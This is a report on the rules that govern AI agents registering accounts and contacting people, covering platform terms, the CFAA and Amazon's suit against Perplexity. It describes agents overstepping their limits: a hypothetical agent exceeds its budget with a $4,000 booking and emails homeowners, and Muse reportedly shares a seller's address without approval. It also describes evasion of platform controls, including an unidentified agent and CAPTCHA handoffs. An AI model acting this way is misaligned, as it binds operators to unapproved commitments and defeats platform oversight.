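# Rules for AI agents that register accounts and contact people on their own

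## What agents do when they sign up or write to strangers

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. An agent asked about dentists can search for practices, open an account on a booking site, write to the receptionist and reserve a time, whereas a chatbot would answer with text. The rules for this conduct come from the contracts that websites offer, laws against unauthorised access to computers, laws on spam and automated calls, and long-standing law on when one person's acts bind another.

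Definitions of an agent differ slightly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that pursue complex goals for a user with limited direct supervision. For example, an agent planning a holiday browses for recommendations, searches for flights and messages the airline to arrange a booking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains technical standards for logging in, emphasizes decisions that the system makes while the model is running. This matters to anyone who later has to work out what happened, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, whereas an ordinary program that registers accounts follows instructions written beforehand. The person who set the agent's task may therefore not know that it included a sign-up.

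### The five parties

The operator is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and for whom it acts; courts often use the term "user". The provider is the company that supplies the agent, and the model developer is the company that trained its AI model. The platform is the website or service where the agent opens or uses an account. A recipient is a person who gets an unsolicited message or call from an agent.

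One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both provider and model developer for its own assistants. When another firm builds an agent on OpenAI's models, that firm is the provider and OpenAI is the model developer. OpenAI made this easier in September 2026 with a managed service that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), keeps agents running for days. Meta is both provider and platform when its agent, Muse, handles a sale on Facebook Marketplace. When people install OpenClaw, a free agent program, on their own computers, no company hosts the agent, so a platform with a complaint has one fewer company to contact.

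### How many people use them

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Setting up an agent is weaker evidence than using it. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

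OpenAI's equivalent is a family of assistants called Dots. They first came with a $100-a-month subscription in September. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a television has dropped in price since its user bought it and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another example, a Dot keeps looking for leads for a small business, and the natural next step would be to write to those strangers. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*), but far fewer people can have a Dot because they come only with paid plans.

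Both products work mainly through accounts that people already hold. Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Muse users connect their email and calendars, and pay through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. Dots can use website logins that their users have saved. An agent that signs in to its operator's account doesn't have to accept a new contract or fill in a registration form.

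A developer had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a discussion site for agents. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that less than a week later the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents. Those agents had posted a little over 100,000 messages, so most of the accounts had presumably posted nothing. The number of registrations shows how fast accounts can be created on a site that lets software register freely, but not how many operators there were, because one person can register many agents.

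### A sign-up, step by step

If a booking site requires new customers to register, the agent first fills in a form with a name, an email address, a password and perhaps a company. It needs no special connection to the site. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* describes the method as a loop in which the system takes a screenshot, the model uses it to choose the next action, a virtual mouse and keyboard carry out that action, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot.

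When an agent fills in a registration form, whose details it enters has legal consequences. The obvious choice has been the operator's name and address. But according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Dots will soon get their own email addresses so that people can copy them in on scheduling threads. If booking sites accept these addresses at registration, their customer lists will include contacts where a message reaches software before it reaches a person.

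The site then verifies the email address or phone number by sending a code or a link. This shows only that whoever responds controls that mailbox or number. An agent with access to the operator's inbox can find the code without help, and the operator may never notice. A code sent by text message usually requires the operator's help, unless the agent can read text messages too.

Many sites add a human test, typically a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Some very capable systems still have trouble with these puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of this happening to a restricted Claude model. The operator can also step in and solve the puzzle. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, which announced an earlier product in 2025, said users could take over the browser at any point. If the operator solves the puzzle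 and hands the browser back, the site has correctly detected a human, even though an agent does everything before and after the test.

Sign-ups often fail at this stage. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists three causes: security measures, software that mistakes agents for scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk), and deliberate bans. Unlike an accidental block, a deliberate ban means the site has refused agents permission. OpenAI has told merchants that, to accept payments from its wallet, they need to make sure their websites are not inadvertently blocking agents.

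Then the agent accepts the platform's terms of service, which are a contract. It ticks a box or presses a button, and the site's log may look the same as if a person had done it. South explains that an agent's click is a less clear record of what a person meant to do than that person's own click or completed form. The agent starts from looser material, such as a forwarded email thread or a photographed invoice with a spoken instruction, and has to work out from this how much authority it has. Someone who typed "find us a venue" may not have been thinking about a contract with a booking site at all.

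The agent's last step is to use the new account for the first time, for example to post, send an enquiry or make a reservation. Providers have concentrated their safeguards on payments. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes a system that gives a Dot a payment token instead of the card number. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this process over time.

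Logins get lighter treatment. The user approves a saved login once, and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Between the approved login and the approved purchase, the Dot could send many messages and agree to many things. Users define what their Dots can do alone, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), so the limits depend largely on their settings. More approval prompts would not necessarily help. South expects people with many agents to face thousands of authorisation requests and to start approving them by reflex.

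### Three routes to a platform

An agent can run in the operator's own browser, on the operator's computer. It uses the operator's logged-in sessions and home or office connection, so its activity looks like the operator's to the platform. Specialists call this impersonation, even when the operator has agreed to it. South wants to replace it with delegated authority, because agents that can't be distinguished from their users leave gaps in accountability. Perplexity's Comet browser runs its agent in the operator's logged-in sessions. OpenAI also had a browser, Atlas, but scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*.

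Each Dot uses a browser on its own cloud computer, so its requests reach the platform from OpenAI's servers. A platform that knows which internet addresses belong to OpenAI can therefore identify this traffic and block all of it at once. OpenAI is also more involved, because the live session is on its equipment. Xcelcor noted that, according to OpenAI, the model does not see the password when a user connects the password manager 1Password.

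A provider's design choices determine how much it can see. Сизов reported that Meta plans a version of Muse's protected workspace that would stop even Meta from viewing users' content. This would be good for privacy but would probably leave Meta with less information to give a platform or recipient that wants to know what an agent did.

The remaining route is an official programming interface, or API, a channel that a platform builds for other software to use. When a user connects a calendar app, for example, a screen lists what the app wants to do, the user agrees, and the platform issues the app a token that the platform can limit or cancel. South and colleagues point out that an agent could get access to a calendar in the same way. But a platform may still not know who is using its API. South criticises the open registration that the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting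 AI models to tools, has relied on. It lets any software obtain credentials, which produces large numbers of anonymous clients.

Agents that operate a screen with a virtual mouse bypass the controls that platforms built into their APIs, which is one reason companies want agents to connect in other ways. Meta is developing a Personal Agent Protocol with partners including Shopify and Walmart so that a customer's agent can deal directly with a business's agent. Osmonbekov reported that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move away from agents that navigate every site "like a human", but expects uneven adoption among businesses that worry about losing touch with their customers.

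How an agent reaches a platform affects the legal result. An agent working in the operator's browser has the operator's permission but may not have the platform's, which is the central issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over shopping in customers' accounts. An API usually has its own terms, so using one can change which contract applies. It can also change which company holds the records.

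### Signatures, identity and authority

Much of the technical work on agents relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed the message, and nobody has changed it since.

A signature can help show which program is making a request, who is behind it, or that this person allowed the program to do this particular thing. Identifying the program and the person does not prove that the person gave permission.

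South and colleagues argue that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted the necessary permissions. They propose a delegation credential, a signed record of what a named operator has allowed a named agent to do. An ordinary sign-up falls far short of that standard and doesn't show the site what the operator authorised. The email code shows control of a mailbox, the puzzle is a rough test for a human, and the ticked box records assent by whoever ticked it.

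### A hypothetical case: the venue booking

In a hypothetical case, an events organiser tells an agent to find a venue and spend at most $2,500. The agent opens accounts at three booking sites and accepts their terms. It emails 60 venues and 15 homeowners whose houses look suitable. Then it makes a non-refundable $4,000 booking. The organiser reviews none of these steps beforehand.

Several people now have grounds for complaint. The venue wants its $4,000 and could not have known about the limit. The organiser never agreed to pay more than $2,500. The homeowners don't run businesses and did not ask for the emails. Any of the booking sites may also have terms that forbid agents from holding accounts.

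In September 2026, a seller on Facebook Marketplace said that Muse had agreed a price with a buyer, given out the seller's home address and arranged a pickup, all without approval (Kanchwala, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own*). This is only the seller's account. If true, it is alarming even without a large sum involved, because a home address is hard to make private again once it has been shared.

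Current safeguards would catch some versions of the venue case. If the agent paid through ChatGPT Wallet, the organiser would see the $4,000 total before approving it. But venues also take bookings by email, where an agent can reply "we accept" to a quote without reaching a checkout page. The organiser might then first hear of the booking when the invoice arrives.

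## Checking whether a service lets an agent hold an account

Whether the organiser's agent could properly open accounts at the three booking sites depends first on each site's terms of service. This question will come up more often as sites require a login for more of their pages. *Reddit will force users to log in* (Bell, 2026) reports that Reddit plans to make people log in just to browse, starting with tests outside the United States. An agent would then need an account even to read what people there say about a venue.

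### Reading the terms

An operator needs to know whether software may create the account and whether software may use it afterwards. A site can require a person to register but allow automation later, or it can let anyone register but forbid all automation.

A service's rules on agent accounts are often spread over several documents. Sites with a programming interface tend to keep their automation rules in separate developer terms, and sellers may have a different contract from buyers. Amazon's shoppers accept its Conditions of Use, for example, but its merchants got their own agent rules on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. Searching each document for "automated", "bot", "robot", "agent", "human" and "on behalf of" will turn up most of the relevant clauses. The document's date also matters, because old versions stay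 online.

Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to visiting software. In late 2025 eBay added a ban on shopping agents to its file. Such files are advisory (Modern Retail, 2025), and eBay put a similar ban in its user agreement a few months later.

Terms of service that never mention AI agents may still exclude them. Older agreements often ban robots, scrapers and "other automated means", which plainly include agents.

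### Rules on who may open an account

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has one of the clearest rules: "You must be a human to create an Account." It doesn't permit accounts registered by bots or other automated methods. An operator could argue that they created the account themselves and the agent was only a tool, like a browser that autofills an address. That argument is hard to defend if the operator never saw the form.

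LinkedIn reaches a similar result through its rules on who can hold an account. Its *User Agreement* (2024) allowed each person one account, in their real name, and prohibited "accounts registered on behalf of others". LinkedIn probably had in mind people who make profiles for someone else, but the wording also covers an agent that registers for its operator. An agent with its own profile would clearly break the real-name rule. LinkedIn replaced this agreement on 3 November 2025 but kept that rule, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also records a ban on using bots to enter LinkedIn, add contacts or send messages, so a member who signs up personally can't hand the account to an agent afterwards.

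Sometimes the purpose of the registration matters. The chat service Discord acts against groups of accounts registered automatically for spamming, even if those accounts have sent very few messages (Discord, 2024).

### Automation through the official interface only

X permits a good deal of automation, but only through its API. X's *Automation rules* (2026) warn that "scripting the X website" may lead to permanent suspension. X's developer guidance prohibits browser automation in general, which covers an agent that looks at screenshots and clicks, even though it isn't running a script in the usual sense. A Dot that posted even a harmless message on X through its cloud browser would probably break this rule.

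X requires written approval before anyone runs an AI bot that replies to posts, even if the bot uses the API. When a user connects an app to an X account, the app's developer must also describe the automated actions and get the user's express consent to them.

Discord separates people from software more strictly. Software gets a bot account, which logs in with a token instead of a password. Discord forbids automating an ordinary account and can terminate the account if someone does. Its developer policy, in force since July 2024, also bars applications from asking users for their passwords or login tokens, even if the users agree. An agent therefore may not impersonate its operator by using the operator's login.

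Reddit also restricted its public API further in August 2026 and told third-party apps to move to its Developer Platform, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Accounts meant for software

Several platforms allow automated accounts, but a person generally has to register them. GitHub calls these "machine accounts". An individual human sets up the account, accepts the terms on its behalf, provides a valid email address and is responsible for what it does. Several people may direct the account, but its owner remains responsible. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one, so someone with ten agents can't give each its own free account.

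According to X's *About automated account labels*, people create and manage automated accounts, and each one stays linked to a human-run account. The profile must carry a label and name the bot's operator. This gives other users someone to complain to, which they don't get when an agent signs up in the ordinary way.

Reddit began putting an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts on 31 March 2026. Developers can register accounts for the label even if they built them outside Reddit's platform, and Reddit encourages people to keep automated and personal accounts separate, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). If an unlabelled account behaves like software, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it.

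Wikipedia requires approval before a bot starts work. Its editors want to know what the bot will do and who runs it. Approval is now less useful for AI agents that write, because in March 2026 the English edition banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from other editions.

Unlike Moltbook, the established services have mostly designed their routes for bot accounts around a developer who sets up a bot once and maintains it. These routes don't suit a personal agent that needs an account at a new site at short notice very well.

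### Agents that identify themselves

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) has a section for agents, which it defines as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must put the word "Agent" and its own name into its user-agent string, the line of text that identifies software to a website. It may not complete a CAPTCHA or imitate the speed or pattern of human typing. It must answer truthfully if asked whether it is human, and stay away if Amazon tells it to.

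The published section of Amazon's terms on agents, dated 30 May 2025, does not limit identified agents to the public parts of the site, although Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, a law firm's note on the Perplexity case, says the terms do. The section does let Amazon restrict any agent at its sole discretion, so Amazon could keep a particular agent out of customers' accounts without changing the terms. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* reports that the section was still in place on 11 August 2026 and that none of the 352 platforms it compared had anything like it.

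eBay instead requires permission. Since 20 February 2026 its agreement has banned automated access without eBay's consent, and the ban names "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" (bots that run on a language model), as PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* reported. It also covers "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". An operator who approves each purchase might hope to be safe, but the words about human review describe only the end-to-end flow. A buy-for-me agent needs eBay's permission either way.

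| Service | Date of the rules | Can an agent sign up unaided? | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30 May 2025 | No express ban, but it may not complete a CAPTCHA | Use an agent that identifies itself, unless Amazon objects |
| GitHub | 27 April 2026 | No | Set up a machine account in person |
| LinkedIn | 3 November 2025 | No | Use the account in person |
| eBay | 20 February 2026 | Only with eBay's permission | Ask eBay, or use an agent it has approved |
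| X | April 2026 | No | Create a labelled account and run it through the API |
| Reddit | 31 March 2026 | Not without risking a human check | Register the account as an app |
| Discord | 8 July 2024 | No, for an ordinary account | Create a bot account |
| Wikipedia | Continuing policy | Not before approval | Apply for approval |

### The provider's part

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity each have usage policies, which are contracts between the provider and the operator. The site an agent visits is not a party to them, so an agent can follow its provider's policy and still break the site's terms. A provider's permission to use a browsing tool does not mean that LinkedIn or eBay has agreed to allow the tool.

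Whether an operator can comply may still depend on the provider. Amazon's agent rules apply to anyone who uses, allows, enables or causes the deployment of an agent, which appears to cover both operators and providers. But someone who downloads a finished product usually can't control its user-agent string. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity then declined to adopt a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A Comet user shopping on Amazon could therefore be in breach of the rules because of Perplexity's decision.

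Platforms with developer terms can act against providers directly. X, for example, may suspend or cut off developers whose apps lead users to break its rules. But it still tells users they are "ultimately responsible" for what connected applications do with their accounts, and advises them to investigate an app before authorising it.

### From a closed account to a lawsuit

The easiest sanction for a platform is to restrict or close the account. X can also hide an account's posts from search results, and Amazon reserves the right to cancel orders. Losing an account that an agent opened an hour ago does little harm, but if the agent was using the operator's own account, the operator could lose years of contacts, messages or purchase records over one errand.

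A platform can also sue for breach of contract. The best-known example is LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from members' public profiles. In November 2022 a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended the next month in a consent judgment, whose terms both sides accepted, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. People often remember the case as a victory for scrapers because earlier that year a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had held that scraping publicly available data was not access "without authorization" under the main US anti-hacking law.

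The fake profiles are the part of the case closest to an agent's sign-up, because an agent that invents a name to get through a registration form is doing something similar on a much smaller scale. The $500,000 is a poor guide to what an ordinary operator might owe, because the parties agreed on the figure and hiQ had built a business on LinkedIn's data. An events organiser with one improper account has probably caused no loss worth suing over.

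Some platforms set damages in advance so they don't have to prove their loss. X's terms do this for viewing posts on a large scale, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* puts the rate at $15,000 per million posts. This is a serious risk for companies that collect data in bulk, but little risk for a person whose agent reads a few threads.

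Breaching a service's terms is not necessarily unlawful access. When the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August 2026, it noted that Amazon could still enforce its restrictions through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray says claims over unfair competition or interference with a company's computers also remain possible.

### Should platforms be free to exclude agents?

Platforms have good reasons to keep some agents out. Reddit reports removing about 100,000 accounts a day, and much of its appeal depends on users believing that they are talking to people. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants users to "know when you're talking to a person and when you're not", Social Media Today reported. A marketplace has to handle disputes when an agent buys the wrong thing. A company that pays for servers normally expects some say in which software uses them.

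However, the account belongs to a customer who chose the agent. Cooley asks whether terms of service should override a user's decision to let an agent act in the user's own account. Customers don't negotiate these terms, and those who dislike them can usually only leave, which is a real loss when the account holds their professional contacts. Consumers in the EU may be better able to object because LinkedIn's 2024 agreement put them under Irish law but preserved the mandatory consumer protections of their home country.

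The argument for excluding agents is weakest when a platform exempts its business partners. eBay worked with OpenAI on a trial of an earlier agent, Operator, and its ban presumably spares ChatGPT but covers shopping tools from Amazon and Perplexity, according to EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*. Amazon, in turn, keeps Perplexity's agent out of its own store. eBay could reasonably reply that it knows who runs a partner's agent and can call them when something breaks, but a rival that offers the same assurances should get the same access.

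Requiring agents to identify themselves seems a better rule than banning them outright. It lets a platform limit their speed, refuse particular transactions and contact whoever is responsible for them. But it will only work if agents that identify themselves have a decent chance of being allowed in. If identifying itself mostly gets an agent blocked, providers will be tempted to do what Perplexity did.

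### The three booking accounts

Suppose the organiser's three booking sites each use a different type of clause. One site accepts only accounts that humans create, so the agent broke the rule when it submitted the form. The organiser should have registered personally, then checked whether the agent could use the account.

Another site permits automation only through its API. Even if the organiser registered the account themselves, the agent would break this rule each time it clicked through the site's pages. The organiser has to either use an agent that can connect through the API or make the booking by hand.

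The remaining site has terms like Amazon's, which allow agents that identify themselves. The account may be allowed there, depending on whether the provider's software sent the right user-agent string and who solved the CAPTCHA, if there was one. The organiser probably doesn't know either of these things, so it would help if the provider recorded them.

Permission to hold an account doesn't include permission to message everybody. X and Discord both prohibit unsolicited automated messages, even from accounts that otherwise follow their rules. If the agent wrote to the 15 homeowners through a booking site with a similar rule, the site could close the account for that alone. Closing it would not necessarily cancel the $4,000 booking, because the closure doesn't settle whether the agent's click bound the organiser.

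## When automated access breaks the law

Breaking a website's terms is usually a contract dispute, but breaking an anti-hacking law can be a crime. The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1984 to protect government computers and those holding national security or financial data, and has since extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every website. Prosecutors enforce the CFAA, and companies that have lost money can also sue under it.

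### What a company has to prove

The most important ruling on agents so far is Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, which Judge Milan Smith wrote for three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It gives five elements of a company's claim. The defendant must have:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation or beyond what was authorised,
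3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

A large platform can meet the $5,000 loss requirement without much difficulty. In the Amazon case, the trial judge counted toward it the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's agent.

Disputes about agents are mostly over access and authorisation, which are easy to confuse. Access means entering a computer system, and authorisation means having permission to enter it. Someone who guesses a stranger's password has accessed the account without authorisation. Someone who reads a screenshot sent by the account's owner has not accessed the account, so it doesn't matter under the CFAA whether the website would have approved.

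### The cases before agents

Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. A Power promotion caused messages to go to its users' friends inside Facebook, and Power continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA. Power could reasonably have taken its users' consent as permission at first, but not after Facebook objected.

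In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money did not exceed his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a system that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Lawyers often describe this rule as a gate that is either open or closed to a given user.

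The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in its 2022 hiQ ruling on scraping. It reasoned that a LinkedIn profile anyone can see without logging in has no access barrier for a scraper to bypass. The judges also worried that platforms with full control over such data could become "information monopolies". The ruling is less useful to an agent working inside an account, because the account is protected by a password.

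*Meta v. BrandTotal*, also from 2022, concerned BrandTotal's browser extension, which recorded what Facebook sent to people who had installed it. A trial court declined to treat this as access to Facebook's computers because the extension only copied data that had already reached the user.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser that works much like Chrome but has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. After the release, Amazon again told Perplexity to keep its agent out of the store, but Comet still accessed the store without disclosing that an agent was at work. Amazon blocked it for a time, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then deliberately altered the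 Assistant's user-agent string.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It argued that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that customers' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon cared more about showing customers ads and sponsored results than about making shopping easier.

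On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, though she had indicated at a hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from sending agents into protected parts of the store and from using or creating accounts to do so, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

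On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, and they sent the case back to the trial court without a final judgment for either side. Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges, and the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

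Amazon then changed its approach and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. This could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it, because the August ruling depends on an account of what Perplexity's servers do.

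Amazon had started blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Manic (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon could not have kept Muse out with a robots.txt file, because the agent had no user-agent name to put in it.

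### Why the judges ruled for Perplexity

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" legally means a person or an organisation. The judges called the Assistant a tool, "however advanced", so only the customer or Perplexity could count as the one who accessed the computer.

To choose between them, the judges looked at which computer communicated with Amazon's. They relied on the description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), filed by a digital rights group and several allies. When a customer opens a page, the customer's browser requests it from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant then analyses the page and may consult Perplexity's servers, but those servers never contact Amazon's. *Van Buren* had defined access as entering a system. The judges concluded that Perplexity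 did not enter Amazon's system by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, and that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

Neither of the two cases the companies relied on most could settle this. In Power Ventures, the court assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether that access was authorised. BrandTotal's extension only recorded data, whereas the Assistant moves around the site and buys things.

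The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil suits under the CFAA, because the same words define the crime. The judges worried too that if Perplexity had committed a crime by accessing Amazon, a customer who asked it to buy something might have aided that crime.

The judges' treatment of the California law is less convincing. That law also covers anyone who *causes* a computer to be accessed, and a company whose servers tell the software where to click arguably does that. The judges replied in a few sentences that the user was still the person accessing Amazon. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision overall but noted that the California law is the broader of the two.

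Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered this harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could count as the one gaining access, and whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. The ruling did not affect Amazon's terms of service.

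They also did not rule on authorisation. Power Ventures therefore still applies to a provider that does access a platform. Its customers' consent will not protect the provider after the platform has told it to stop.

### The case for Amazon

Amazon made its strongest argument in its request for a new hearing, which MediaPost described in *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon argued that if a user types "order paper towels" without naming a shop and Perplexity's "reasoning layer" picks Amazon, the user never decided to visit Amazon. The reasoning layer also has the Assistant present the stored login and directs it through the pages behind the login.

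The CFAA requires intentional access, which is a difficulty for the ruling because it is odd to say that people intentionally accessed an online shop they had not thought of. The events organiser, who asked for a venue and left the agent to find the booking sites, is in the same position. One answer is that users who choose to run an agent in a browser logged in to their accounts accept that it will use some of them. That is reasonable for accounts the user already has, but less so for accounts the agent opens.

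In its public statement, Amazon also argued that agents such as Comet should behave like other intermediaries, including food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which work openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. This is a fair description of good business etiquette, and it may help Amazon's contract claim, but it does less to support a hacking claim. A restaurant can refuse to work with a delivery app, but few people would say that a courier who collects a customer's order there has broken in.

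Amazon also objected on procedural grounds, saying that the Ninth Circuit judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling would "occupy the field" in an area with little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). Appeals courts normally give trial judges some latitude on injunctions, but not when the trial judges get the law wrong, which the Ninth Circuit said had happened here.

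### The civil liberties groups' case

Several groups supported Perplexity because they feared how platforms would use a broad hacking law. Karr, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* for the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech and the press. They argue that a service that fetches information at a user's request "stands in the user's shoes", so a user who may see an order history may also let software see it.

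Their other main objection is that if a company's cease-and-desist letter is enough to turn ordinary browsing into a federal crime, companies get to decide what is criminal. Karr and colleagues expect platforms to use this power against journalists and researchers they dislike. They point out that Meta threatened New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to share the political ads they saw on Facebook. They also cite a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, delayed or changed, often because the researchers feared being sued.

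The survey shows that legal threats deter research, but a narrower Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) removes only some of those threats, because platforms can still sue over their terms of service. Many of the research tools in the brief only record what volunteers see, so they are more like BrandTotal's extension than an agent that spends money. A court could therefore have ruled against Perplexity without putting most of those tools at legal risk.

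The Electronic Frontier Foundation says that risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) often comes up when it advises developers, even those who only make tools for others. The cost of defending a lawsuit may be enough to end a small developer's project, even if the developer would have won.

### An agent on its provider's servers

The ruling is much less helpful to an agent that runs in the cloud. Suppose the organiser asks a Dot to log in to an existing account at a booking site that has already told OpenAI to keep its agents out. OpenAI's computer sends the request and receives the page, whereas Perplexity prevailed because the user's own computer did both.

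If a court found that OpenAI had accessed the site, the rest of the claim could be fairly easy to prove. Under Power Ventures, the access would be unauthorised because the site had refused it, even though the organiser had agreed. The Dot would obtain information by reading pages behind the login. The site would also have to show $5,000 of loss, perhaps from investigating and blocking the traffic. Ropes & Gray therefore advises developers that the risk is lower when the user's device remains the point of contact with other companies' systems.

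OpenAI could reasonably argue that the organiser is the one accessing the booking site, through a browser that runs in a data centre. The argument would follow a copyright case that Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls in comments on McCarthy's post. Cablevision, a television company, let customers record programmes on its own machines, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. The comparison is weaker for an agent, which makes many choices of its own, than for a recorder that copies the programme it is told to copy. Once the site has objected, the site probably has the better argument.

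This result would be awkward because the agent in a customer's own browser, which is harder to spot, would have stronger legal protection. Providers that want to avoid hacking claims now have a reason to choose that design. An OpenClaw agent on the operator's own computer also carries less legal risk, at least for the people who wrote the program.

### What the operator risks

If the user is the one accessing the site, the user is the one who needs authorisation. Most operators have it when their agent logs in to their own account, because they hold the account and the password. Under *Van Buren*, using an account in a way the site's owner dislikes is different from entering an off-limits part of the system. The Ninth Circuit thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make Comet's users criminals.

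Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its customers instead. It could try a contract claim, though suing customers over everyday purchases would be bad for business.

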